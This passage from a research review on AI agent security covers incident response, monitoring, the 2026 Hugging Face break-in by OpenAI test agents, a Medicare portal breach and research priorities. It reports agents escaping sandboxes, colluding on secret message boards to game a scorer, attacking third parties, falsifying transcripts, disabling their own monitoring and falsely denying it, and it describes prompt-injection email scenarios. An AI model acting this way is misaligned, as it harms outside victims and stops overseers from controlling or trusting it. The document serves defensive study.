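Testing single agents is still worthwhile because one resistant agent can break the chain. The company should also test all three together with the same planted emails, then give one agent all the tools and compare the results. Published tests of whole systems offer limited guidance on defences. Of the 44 that Yang and colleagues audited, 42 tested an attack or failure, and only 16 of these also tested a defence. In 42 of the 44, no agent could join during the test. Their attack success rates are hard to compare because some count messages, while others count agents or whole runs. Mallah says that nobody has validated a method for detecting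 coordination that emerges among agents.

### Where evidence of prevention is thinnest

Chu sorted 116 papers published up to April 2026 by the part of the system under attack and the time over which the attack develops. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, including attacks through the tool ecosystem that develop across sessions. Three of those seven had documented attacks. One person did all the sorting, so the exact counts are uncertain. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a survey from March, found that 11 of 12 defence systems controlled the use of tools and none protected memory.

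The findings on memory are already out of date. Motwani tests planted entries over many sessions and cites several other defences published since the spring. The gap in research on third-party tools has lasted longer. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies of agents that research questions on the web, and none covered an attacker who controls a tool server or a sub-agent.

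Third-party tools therefore have the least direct evidence of effective prevention, even though criminal use of them is the most clearly documented. Defences for groups of agents have some laboratory results, mostly from closed groups. For the office assistant, the simplest response is to install very few add-ons and give each one only the access it needs.

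## How can a misbehaving agent be detected, stopped and recovered from?

An office assistant with few add-ons and narrow permissions can still do harm, so a company using one needs ways to notice the harm, stop the assistant and repair what it changed. OpenAI had to do all of this after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI had seen warning signs about six weeks earlier and let the work continue.

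### What to record, and who should write it

Suppose the customer list has left the company. An investigator will want to know what the assistant had read, what it then did and whose authority it used. Siddik recommends preserving both network records and transcripts, which contain the text a model received and produced. For the office assistant, a useful set of records would include:

- the full text the model received at each step, including emails and search results
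- every tool call, with its time, inputs and result
- the identity and token behind each call, and the decision of any rule or approver
- every change to memory or to a customer record, with the earlier version
- the versions of the model, scaffolding, skills and permission rules in use
- network traffic, recorded by equipment the assistant cannot reach

These records contain private correspondence, so the company also has to protect them and decide how long to keep them.

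Ordinary software should write the records of an agent's actions, because the agent's own account is weak evidence. The clearest support comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR studied about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. Some agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they wrongly expected an automated scorer to check them. Roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified entries, though the falsification was always small in scale.

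The transcripts were still valuable because they included the agents' written reasoning, which showed agents joining the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. An investigator should use such text but compare it with a record made elsewhere. If the office assistant's transcript shows it opening a delivery schedule, but the file system's log shows it opening the customer list, the investigator should rely on the file system's log.

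### From an alarm to a safe state

Records help during an incident only if something checks them as they arrive and can act on what it finds. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, with software to enforce it. For the planted email about a late delivery, the response could go like this:

1. The file system refuses the assistant's request for the customer list. Monitoring software matches the refusal to a rule that treats such a request, during a delivery enquiry, as an alarm.
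2. Software outside the model blocks further tool calls and holds outgoing mail. It does not ask the assistant to stop, because the attacker may control the model's response.
3. The identity service revokes the task's tokens. Staff also replace any other credential the assistant could have read, since a copy may exist elsewhere.
4. The monitoring software saves the transcript, the memory and the logs before anyone cleans up.
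5. An investigator finds the planted paragraph and checks whether other assistants received the same email.
6. Staff restore the memory and customer records to versions from before the email arrived, then re-enter the legitimate changes made since.
7. Someone tests the repaired assistant on the same email in isolation, and a manager decides whether to restart it.

Step 5 may be slow. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. In-Q-Tel therefore wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment. The plan covers what to do with the system during the investigation, who makes decisions, and when to keep watching a suspicious system instead of stopping it. For example, the office assistant might keep sorting mail but lose the ability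 to send it. This fits the six cyber agencies' advice from May to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, as quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*.

False alarms limit how drastic an automatic response can be. Suppose the assistant takes 10,000 actions a month, one of which is harmful, and a monitor catches 89% of harmful actions, the rate Hyrax reported for Anthropic's auto mode classifier. If the monitor also flags 1% of harmless actions, a figure chosen only for illustration, it will raise about 100 false alarms a month, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. If every alarm shut down the whole assistant, it would stop about three times a day, and an attacker could trigger alarms to keep it offline. Cancelling the identity of a single task is much less disruptive, so the company can do that automatically and leave a full shutdown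 to a person or to a more reliable alarm.

### The ten practices of October 2026

The policy for automatic responses is part of the ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. The agencies group them into five stages. The last column of the table shows one way to apply each stage to the office assistant.

| Stage | Practices | For the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build organisational and staff readiness. | Narrow permissions, a tested way to switch it off, and a practice drill |
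| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. | Alarms on refused requests, with settings the assistant cannot change |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity. | Saved transcripts, revoked tokens and held mail |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming. | A test with the planted email before restarting |
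| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | Prompt warnings to customers whose details leaked |

Many of the technical controls are familiar, such as least privilege and a short list of permitted network addresses. Others reflect the summer's events. The agencies advise developers to limit communication between agents to intended channels, and to find and restrict any place where an agent could leave something for later. They also tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The July break-in supports this assumption, which is more pessimistic than the one most companies make about their own software.

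To improve readiness, the agencies recommend drills, a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and independent auditors. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) adds that they want executives more closely involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. The agencies also caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, but METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers relied almost entirely on AI monitors during tests because there was too much data for people to read.

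The practices in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, particularly when the models are unreleased or have reduced safeguards. The document says only that the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents, but NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organisation using this kind of AI to adopt them. The company with the office assistant can use most of them, though it has no model weights to guard.

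Hijacking is largely outside the document's scope, because control incidents involve only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. The theft of the customer list would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, but an assistant that got around a rule on its own to send the same list could cause a control incident. The company usually won't know which kind of incident it has when it is first alerted, so it should block the assistant and save the evidence first, then classify the incident later.

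The agencies also ask each organisation to score the severity of incidents but leave a common scale to future work. Until there is one, two developers could score similar incidents very differently.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran in a sandbox with some safeguards disabled so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

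No person had told the agents to attack. Faults in the test had made many of their tasks impossible. They cooperated to find a way to get a passing score anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the attack the most severe activity of this kind that the company has identified from its models. OpenAI at first understood it mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

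*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the earlier events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The table combines that timeline, up to July 4, with METR's findings.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Agents in training begin leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service |
| May 26 | Agents gain indirect access to the internet |
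| July 4 | Agent activity causes an outage; OpenAI revokes the compromised credentials, deletes the messages and repairs the flaw |
| July 8 | Agents in a new evaluation start another message board |
| July 11 | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| July 12 | Many of the agents' runs end, and the attack winds down |

The attack came 46 days after the first internet access. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping the sandbox in late May and let the evaluation run. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Under the October definitions, the May escape would probably have been a control incident in its own right, calling for a review of containment before work resumed.

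The July 4 cleanup illustrates why the agencies made that review a separate practice. OpenAI repaired the flaw the agents had used and deleted their messages, but the deletion did not remove the conditions that had led agents to write them. Within four days, agents were communicating without permission again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the message board as "wiped and rebuilt".

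OpenAI also did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It found out when it asked to have some credentials revoked and learned that somebody had already revoked them because of the attack. Outsiders had therefore noticed the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Monitoring also cannot be credited with ending the attack, because METR could not determine why so many agents stopped early on July 12.

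OpenAI argues that its product guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the main missing safeguard was monitoring internal tests to the same standard as customer use. That seems plausible, but it is OpenAI's own judgement after the event. Better detection might also have changed little without a rule for stopping the run, because OpenAI had already noticed the escape in May.

METR's findings about the agents' behaviour deserve more trust than the account of OpenAI's response, because METR did not investigate that response. OpenAI decided which dates and questions were in scope and could redact non-public information, though METR reported no important redactions beyond those it noted. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable", and a small fraction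 of the activity was missing from its data.

Other developers had similar failures. Siddik describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real organisations' systems from a test environment run by another company. The instructions described the environment as an offline simulation, but it had live internet access. Testing the connection before the run could have revealed this. Johnson reports in CyberScoop that, according to some researchers at AI companies, hundreds or even thousands of such escapes may have occurred over the summer. Poor monitoring makes that number very hard to check.

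### The Medicare portal and the weakened monitors

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, at least two months later, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The reported dates do not show how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow reporting. Australia's prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

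The clearest missing safeguard after the June breach was prompt notification, whichever technical control had failed. Until the portal's operators knew about the breach, they could not look for stolen data, replace credentials or close the gap. The direct effects were minor partly by luck, because nobody in the government could limit them.

On October 20 OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring meant to keep them safe. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. It is unclear how long the monitoring stayed weak before anyone noticed.

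The missing safeguard here was separation between the agents and their monitors. An agent that can change its own monitoring has too much access, whatever its reasons for using it. If the office assistant's account can edit the alarm rules, the company should move those rules to an account that only the security staff can use, and raise an alarm whenever a monitor stops reporting. The false denial is another reason not to settle an investigation by asking the agent what it did.

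### Who tells the victims?

Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had chosen to run the agent that breached its systems. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the October practices for leaving such third-party victims dangerously exposed.

This criticism seems largely right. The practices do include coordination with affected parties and a channel for outside reports, but both are voluntary and depend on the organisation whose agent caused the harm. The practices don't give victims a right to be warned by any deadline. A developer would also struggle to warn a victim if, like OpenAI in July, it didn't know that its agents had reached them.

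A planned US rule shows what a deadline might look like. It would require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The Medicare delay was at least twenty times as long. However, Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) that the rule was still awaiting White House review on November 10. The rule would also mainly give the government information from infrastructure operators, and would not by itself make an AI developer warn the people its agent had harmed.

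NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work on collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users. Meanwhile, the company with the office assistant could write a notification deadline into its contract with the model's developer and name someone to warn its own customers.

### Decoys

A decoy, or honeypot, looks valuable but has no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. Decoys are therefore an appealing way to reduce false alarms. For example, the company could place a fake customer list among its files and raise an alarm if the assistant opened it. The alarm would be most reliable if ordinary searches skipped the file, since an innocent search for a customer's name might otherwise open it.

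Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) propose using decoys to attract hostile agents from outside, so that defenders can watch how such agents work in real conditions. A decoy reveals an intrusion, but defenders need more evidence to show that the intruder is an agent and not a person or a simple script. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that knowledge of hostile agents' signatures and behaviour is "almost entirely lacking", so defenders have little to compare an intruder with.

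Their case for agent decoys still rests mostly on what decoys could do. They ask governments and philanthropists to fund research on the design, and people who already run decoys to start collecting data on agents. A decoy also reveals nothing about an attacker who never touches it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident studied their surroundings in great detail, so a capable agent might learn to recognise and avoid a crude decoy.

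### Defence at machine speed

During the Hugging Face incident, the agents posted an average of about ten messages or files a minute for five days. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of its first message. People could not have followed all of this as it happened. That is the best argument for automated monitoring, though it gives less reason to trust the monitors that exist.

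Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success. In a simple model, an attack needs n steps and defenders detect and stop it at each step with probability d, so the chance that it finishes is (1 − d)^n. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models on a simulated intrusion with 32 steps. Under the simple model, an attack of that length would finish 52% of the time if the chance of detection per step were 2%, 19% of the time if it were 5%, and about 3% of the time if it were 10%.

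The model depends on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the steps are independent, but an attacker who looks like an ordinary user at one step will probably look like one at the next. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also expect agents to vary their methods and to spread an attack over several models and providers, so that no single monitor covers much of it. The second assumption is that detection stops the attack. In OpenAI's case, people detected several steps but the agents carried on, so in practice d was close to zero at those steps.

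Several claims about fast defence therefore still need testing under realistic conditions. These include OpenAI's claim that its product guardrails would have caught the July attack, and the claim that AI systems can sort large numbers of alerts without discarding the important ones. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that AI companies develop and test such tools with defenders, which suggests that they don't regard the question as settled. A useful test would measure the share of attacks detected, false alarms, and the time from the first hostile action to an effective stop. It should also let the attacking agents adapt to the monitor.

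There is better evidence that AI can speed up an investigation. Hugging Face reported using language models to reconstruct the attack in hours, according to Siddik, who treats the account as preliminary. Safety filters on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyse the real attack commands, because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A company that plans to rely on AI during an incident should check in advance that it has a model that will analyse such commands.

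## Which research should come first, and how should effort be divided?

Nearly every defence described so far needs more research, and nobody can pay for all of it at once. Several groups of experts have published research agendas that cover largely the same problems, but most don't rank them. One 2026 agenda scores its projects, but ranking them by importance gives an almost completely different order from ranking them by cost-effectiveness.

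### What each group of experts asks for

Nichols and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks, RAND and Schmidt Sciences label each task in their 2025 roadmap as an open problem or as a research, engineering or communication need. For example, a bill of materials for agents is an engineering need, while finding out how stealthy an agent can be is a research need. Participants in the workshop behind the roadmap did not prioritize these tasks, but they agreed that a standard platform for simulating and testing agents would help with all of them. The platform would imitate real settings such as a company network or a power grid, and any developer could use it or easily build a copy.

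The test results in earlier sections are hard to compare because rival teams tested CaMeL with different settings, and developers ran their own models with safeguards that competing models lacked. A shared testing platform would help, but a fixed set of attacks soon becomes outdated, so somebody would have to keep paying for new ones.

Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The summary for policymakers names six research directions for agents and does not rank them:

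- safer designs and sandboxes
- benchmarks that better predict reliability in real use
- defences against prompt injection
- live monitoring, with a way to intervene
- red-teaming of several agents together
- ways to identify and authenticate agents

Casper and Mindermann also argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers therefore need stronger incentives to use those methods, as well as better methods. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this argument, since OpenAI saw agents escape the sandbox in May and let the work continue.

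The US government's inquiry into agent security produced a third set of views. CAISI asked which areas of research should come first, but it told respondents with little time to start with nine other questions. The replies are therefore probably better evidence about threats than about research priorities. Riggs and colleagues found that respondents wanted the government to coordinate by offering guidance, helping people share information and promoting standards, none of which requires a scientific breakthrough.

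The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* summarises more than 80 of the replies. Respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of writing a new one. They also repeatedly asked for shared infrastructure, such as benchmarks for agents and a public database of AI vulnerabilities.

Individual replies differ more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI developers, asks for research and guidance in five areas in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026): tool access, interaction between agents, resistance to prompt injection, reliability in high-stakes work, and evaluation. The OpenID Foundation (2026) argues that nobody can properly answer the inquiry's other questions without addressing how agents authenticate. Trade groups also asked for research on agent identity, according to Cybersecurity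 Dive.

In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) are more concerned about groups of agents. They want CAISI to study secret collusion, failures that cascade from one agent to another, and the spread of planted instructions. They cite a simulation of a million agents talking in random pairs, in which a jailbreak (a text that defeats a model's safety training) began in one agent's memory and reached every agent within 27 to 31 rounds. They point out that real deployments are less uniform than the simulation.

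| Source | Main request for agents | Does it rank its requests? |
|---|---|---|
| Nichols and colleagues | A shared test platform | No, but the platform supports all the other tasks |
| Casper and Mindermann | Six research directions, and wider use of existing methods | Not in the summary |
| Riggs and colleagues, on the replies to CAISI | Guidance, information-sharing and standards | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Five areas, with public investment in evaluation | No |
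| OpenID Foundation | Identity and authentication | Treats identity as a precondition |
| Hayum and colleagues | Research on groups of agents, and standards for verifying identity | No |
| Gekker and colleagues | Permission frameworks, by importance | Yes, with scores |

### What they agree on, and what they dispute

In nearly all these lists, experts ask for better ways to limit what an agent can reach and for more realistic tests. Many respondents to CAISI also said that a model's own resistance to attack is not enough, and asked for at least one layer of deterministic enforcement outside the model.

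The main dispute is over which research must come first. People tend to recommend work close to their own. The OpenID Foundation draws on a community of identity specialists, and the Frontier Model Forum's members would benefit from publicly funded ways to evaluate their products. These interests don't make either organization wrong, but they are a reason to look at what each kind of research would do for a particular deployment.

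Better identity checks alone would not stop the theft of the customer list, because a planted email can make the office assistant send out a list it has permission to read, even if its identity is perfectly verified. But the company needs the assistant to have its own identity in order to give it narrower permissions than the employee has. A test platform wouldn't stop the theft either, but the company needs tests to find out whether the measures it has bought would. Research on collusion would not help a company with one assistant, though it could matter a great deal to one that runs hundreds.

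### How *AI Security Priorities* scored its projects

Gekker and colleagues tried to settle such questions by asking experts for numbers. Their July 2026 agenda, *AI Security Priorities*, is the work of authors from the security company Irregular, RAND and several other organisations. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They interviewed five experts, out of 30 they had invited, and drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects.
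2. Fourteen people attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They suggested more projects and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. The final list had 68 projects.
3. Seven other experts, out of about 20 invited, rated how much effort each project would take. Effort here includes organisational complexity and the difficulty of coordination as well as money.
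4. Two researchers searched public sources for existing efforts on each project, mostly from the past five years. They left out work too small to make substantial progress, such as student projects.

Gekker and colleagues then converted the importance ratings. A rating of 1 became −10, 2 became 0, 3 became 1, 4 became 10 and 5 became 100. They say these values reflect the wording of the guide that the raters used. They averaged the converted ratings and calculated:

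cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The agenda covers AI security in general, and only four of its 18 final priority areas are specifically about governing agents. Many of the others are about protecting AI developers and their models, for example with background checks on staff or tamper-proof hardware for model weights. The table shows the four agent projects and, for comparison, three others. The last column is importance divided by cost-effectiveness, which is the combined figure for effort and existing work that the formula must have used.

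| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Implied effort × (existing efforts + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission frameworks for agents | 46.00 | 0.03 | about 1,500 |
| Formal verification of security properties | 35.20 | 0.03 | about 1,200 |
| Risk management framework for agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | 39 |
| Threat models of AI attacking its own host systems | 29.13 | 0.65 | 45 |
| Posture assessment of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
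| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 | 14 |
| Hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 | 4 |

In the published top tens, permission frameworks rank third by importance, formal verification ninth and the risk management framework tenth. The risk management framework also ranks fourth by cost-effectiveness, and the threat models rank fifth. Posture assessment has the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, but that top ten omits it because it was already on the importance list. "Posture assessment" here means audits of AI companies and their systems, so the score is little help in deciding whether a company should assess one office assistant.

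### Why the two rankings differ so much

Permission frameworks score 1.25 times as high as posture assessment on importance, but posture assessment scores 58 times as high on cost-effectiveness. This implies that the combined figure for effort and existing work is about 70 times as large for permission frameworks. Because the cost-effectiveness score of 0.03 is rounded, the true ratio could be from about 60 to nearly 90.

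Across all 20 projects with published scores, importance varies by a factor of about five, while the combined figure for effort and existing work varies by a factor of around 500. The cost-effectiveness ranking therefore mostly reflects how easy and how neglected the projects are. The resource hub ranks first even though its average importance, 8.75, is below the value assigned to a single rating of 4.

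A ranking by cost-effectiveness may be what a small funder needs. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* describes the most cost-effective projects as foundational work, such as shared resources and incident response practices, and says the most important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research. Someone with a modest budget could build the resource hub this year but could not deter a foreign state. However, the hub can use only so much money, so its high score does not help a larger funder decide how to spend the rest of the budget.

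The factor of 70 is hard to check because the methods appendix gives neither the effort ratings nor the number of existing efforts. If the effort scale had run from 1 to 5, permission frameworks would have needed more than 250 existing efforts to score so low. That seems implausible for a field that Gekker and colleagues call "relatively nascent". They also say existing efforts had the least influence of the three factors, so the effort scale was probably very steep, in which case the ratings of seven people account for most of the difference.

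Those ratings also apply to each project as a whole. The raters took permission frameworks to cover every way in which AI models interact with the outside world. Finishing all of that would take enormous effort, but a funder could pay for only part of it. Gekker and colleagues suggest several smaller pieces, such as a study of which existing identity tools work for agents and a catalogue of permission failures in early deployments. Either might be very good value, which can't be judged from a score for the whole programme.

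Effort estimates can also go out of date quickly. Formal verification has always been slow and expensive, but Gekker and colleagues expect AI coding agents to make it much cheaper. If they are right, it could become considerably more cost-effective even if its importance stays the same.

### How much one rater can change

A different weakness of the importance ranking is that a few enthusiastic ratings largely determine a project's score, because a 5 counts for ten times as much as a 4. If all 14 participants rate a project and one of them changes a 4 to a 5, the average rises by 90/14, or 6.4 points, which is almost half the 13.8-point gap between first and tenth place.

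Many projects had fewer than 14 ratings, because participants could skip some. The published averages and standard deviations are precise enough to reconstruct several sets of ratings:

- Nine people rated the project in first place, a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. They gave it four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2.
- Twelve people rated permission frameworks, and gave them five 5s, five 4s and two 3s.

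For permission frameworks, one changed rating shifts their result by 7.5 points. They would have ranked first if one person had rated them 5 instead of 4, and would have dropped to a tie for fifth if one person had rated them 4 instead of 5.

The conversion also changes the order. On the original scale, the deterrence strategy, which ranks first, averages 4.0, while permission frameworks average 4.25. The risk management framework for agents, which ranks tenth, also averages 4.0. Of the two projects that average 4.0, the deterrence strategy ranks higher because a larger share of its raters gave it a 5.

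The steep scale is defensible. Research projects may well differ in value by a factor of ten, and if the raters meant that a 5 was ten times as valuable as a 4, a plain average would lose that information. But a steep scale needs many more raters to give a stable order, and Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that it may amplify extreme ratings. They also acknowledge that they recruited experts through professional networks, which may have left out some points of view.

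It is safest to treat the top ten as a group, because a dozen ratings are too few to determine whether permission frameworks belong in first place or fifth. The experts clearly thought permission frameworks were important, and they disagreed less about them than about the deterrence strategy.

### Are existing efforts equal and interchangeable?

The "+ 1" in the formula stands for the new project someone might fund. Gekker and colleagues had no information about the size or quality of existing efforts, so they divided the value of solving a problem equally among them and the new project. If 12 efforts already exist, a thirteenth gets credit for one thirteenth of the value.

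Treating all efforts as equal is a sensible starting point when nothing else is known, but they clearly aren't equal. A government programme with a large staff counts the same as a small project that just meets the minimum size. The count also depends on what two researchers could find and how they grouped it. If they had found one existing effort on a research project, finding a second would cut that project's score by a third. A cut of that size would put posture assessment behind the red-teaming specifications.

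Existing efforts may also fail. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and broke most of them. Under the formula, twelve such defences would count as twelve existing efforts, and a thirteenth team would get very little credit even though the problem is still open.

Suppose each team has the same independent chance, p, of solving a problem, and one solution is enough. A thirteenth team makes a difference only if the first twelve all fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^12. The table compares the value of the thirteenth team with that of the first.

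| Chance that each team succeeds | Value of a thirteenth team, relative to a first | Value under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 6.9% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 7.7% |

The formula works well in the middle row, but it greatly underestimates the value of another attempt at a hard problem and overestimates it for an easy one. Resistance to prompt injection looks like a hard problem, so many earlier attempts are a weak reason to avoid it. However, this reasoning assumes that the attempts are independent, which is optimistic. If all thirteen teams train models in much the same way, they will probably fail for the same reason, and a funder would do better to look for a team with a different approach.

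Efforts can also help or hinder one another. A good test platform makes every defence project more useful, because the teams learn sooner what works. But if five groups publish incompatible standards for how agents prove their identity, a sixth may make things worse.

### Who benefits from the recommendations

Gekker and colleagues declare their conflicts of interest. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, model evaluation and auditing, and two of those three co-founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring agents and could benefit from the chapter on governing agents.

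The second- and third-highest cost-effectiveness scores went to posture assessment and red-teaming specifications, which are close to what Irregular sells. This is a reason for caution, though not evidence of bias. Workshop participants set the importance scores, and separate experts rated effort. RAND also gave the declaration to its peer reviewers, who had no financial interest in the outcome, and asked them to check whether the method could favour the authors' businesses. One recommendation goes against Irregular's interest. Gekker and colleagues write that government-run red-teaming, with access to intelligence, can be better than what commercial firms provide.

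Publishing the effort ratings and the list of existing efforts would be the most useful safeguard, because other researchers could then recalculate the scores with different assumptions.

### Dividing effort by expected loss

A company that runs an agent can approach the question differently and estimate how much each measure would save. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

expected loss = attempts × success rate × damage per success

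Suppose the office assistant receives 200 planted emails a year and 1% of them succeed. While the assistant can email files to any address, each success costs the company $100,000 on average. If the company removes that permission, an attacker can still falsify records or mislead the employee, but the average cost falls to $10,000. Employees then have to send files to new addresses themselves, which takes $30,000 worth of their time each year. The figures are invented for illustration.

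| Choice | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected loss per year | Lost working time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1% | $100,000 | $200,000 | none | $200,000 |
| Halve the success rate | 0.5% | $100,000 | $100,000 | none | $100,000 |
| Remove the permission | 1% | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Do both | 0.5% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |

Removing the permission is the better choice here, even after accounting for the lost time. In general, removing a permission reduces the expected loss more than halving the success rate does if the permission accounts for more than half of that loss. To be the better choice overall, the extra reduction must also exceed the cost of making some work harder. Once the company has removed the permission, a more resistant model saves only another $10,000.

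The result depends heavily on the number of attempts. If the assistant received five planted emails a year instead of 200, the company's expected loss would be $5,000. Removing the permission would then cost far more than it saved, so the company should keep the permission and choose the more resistant model.

Attackers can also respond to a halved success rate by sending twice as many emails, which returns the expected loss to $200,000. If they send twice as many emails after the company has removed the permission, the total rises only from $50,000 to $70,000. Removing the permission also helps when no attacker is involved, because an assistant that misreads a request cannot send the wrong file to a stranger. Hayum and colleagues similarly write that the scope of an agent's permitted actions determines the potential impact of any compromise. The company chooses that scope directly, whereas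 the success rate depends largely on the model's developer and the attacker.

The company should not rely on the calculation alone, because it probably does not know how many planted emails it receives, and its estimate of the damage may be little better than a guess. It should also do the calculation separately for each kind of attack, because the most damaging attacks may succeed less often than average.

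The expected loss is also the same for a certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion. The company could survive the first but perhaps not the second. A government has even more reason to care about the difference, because one email that works on a popular model could hijack thousands of assistants on the same day. A company that counts only its own costs will also leave out the harm to customers whose details leak.

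### From one company to a whole field

Somebody who funds research may reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose 10,000 companies have the same losses and use the same assistant, built on the same model. If the developer halves the success rate of attacks, every company saves $100,000 as soon as it receives the update. A better tool for managing permissions saves $150,000 at each company that sets it up properly, and nothing at the others. Two-thirds of the companies would have to set up the tool properly for it to save as much in total as the better model.

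Adoption on that scale would be unusual, judging by zero trust, which only 18% of IT companies had fully adopted. If the same share adopted the permission tool, it would save about a quarter as much as the better model. This suggests that permissions research should focus on making narrow permissions easy to set up or making them the default, because a more sophisticated scheme that few companies use would save very little.

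It also gives some support to Casper and Mindermann's argument about existing methods, because a new kind of test does little for an organisation that doesn't test its AI tools. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which 66% of organisations expected AI to significantly affect cybersecurity in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them.

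### Where effort goes now

Money and staff time would be the best measures of present effort, but the available figures mostly count papers and so omit developers' unpublished work on their own products. The reviews by Chu and by Yang and colleagues suggest that published research favours attacks over defences, and single tasks over long periods of use. The emphasis on attacks is partly reasonable, since a defence is hard to judge before somebody has attacked it. But the shortage of research on defences for outside tools is difficult to justify when criminals have already published hundreds of malicious skills.

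A gap in the literature isn't always worth filling. Researchers may have avoided a topic because it is unimportant or because nobody knows how to make progress. Neither reason applies to research on outside tools, since the attacks are real and there are obvious experiments to run, such as measuring how many malicious skills get past a given combination of scanning, signing and limits on outgoing traffic.

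### Who should pay for what

Nichols and colleagues ended their roadmap by asking which tasks are critical for security but unlikely to become products. The answer would help to divide the effort. Their workshop did not provide one, but the evidence so far suggests a rough division.

Model developers have good commercial reasons to pay for resistance to hijacking, because customers can compare models. They already spend money on training, classifiers and attack competitions, so public grants for the same work would add relatively little. Independent testing is the exception, because a developer has less reason to pay for attacks that make its own model look bad, or for tests that use the same safeguards on every model.

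Companies that deploy agents should pay to set up their own permissions, since they know which tasks matter and receive most of the savings. They are less likely to pay for open standards that help their competitors just as much. Governments and philanthropists are better placed to fund those standards, the shared test platform, and research on outside tools and groups of agents. According to the Technology Policy Institute, a trade association for app developers warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of a giant cloud company. The shared platform should therefore be cheap to run.

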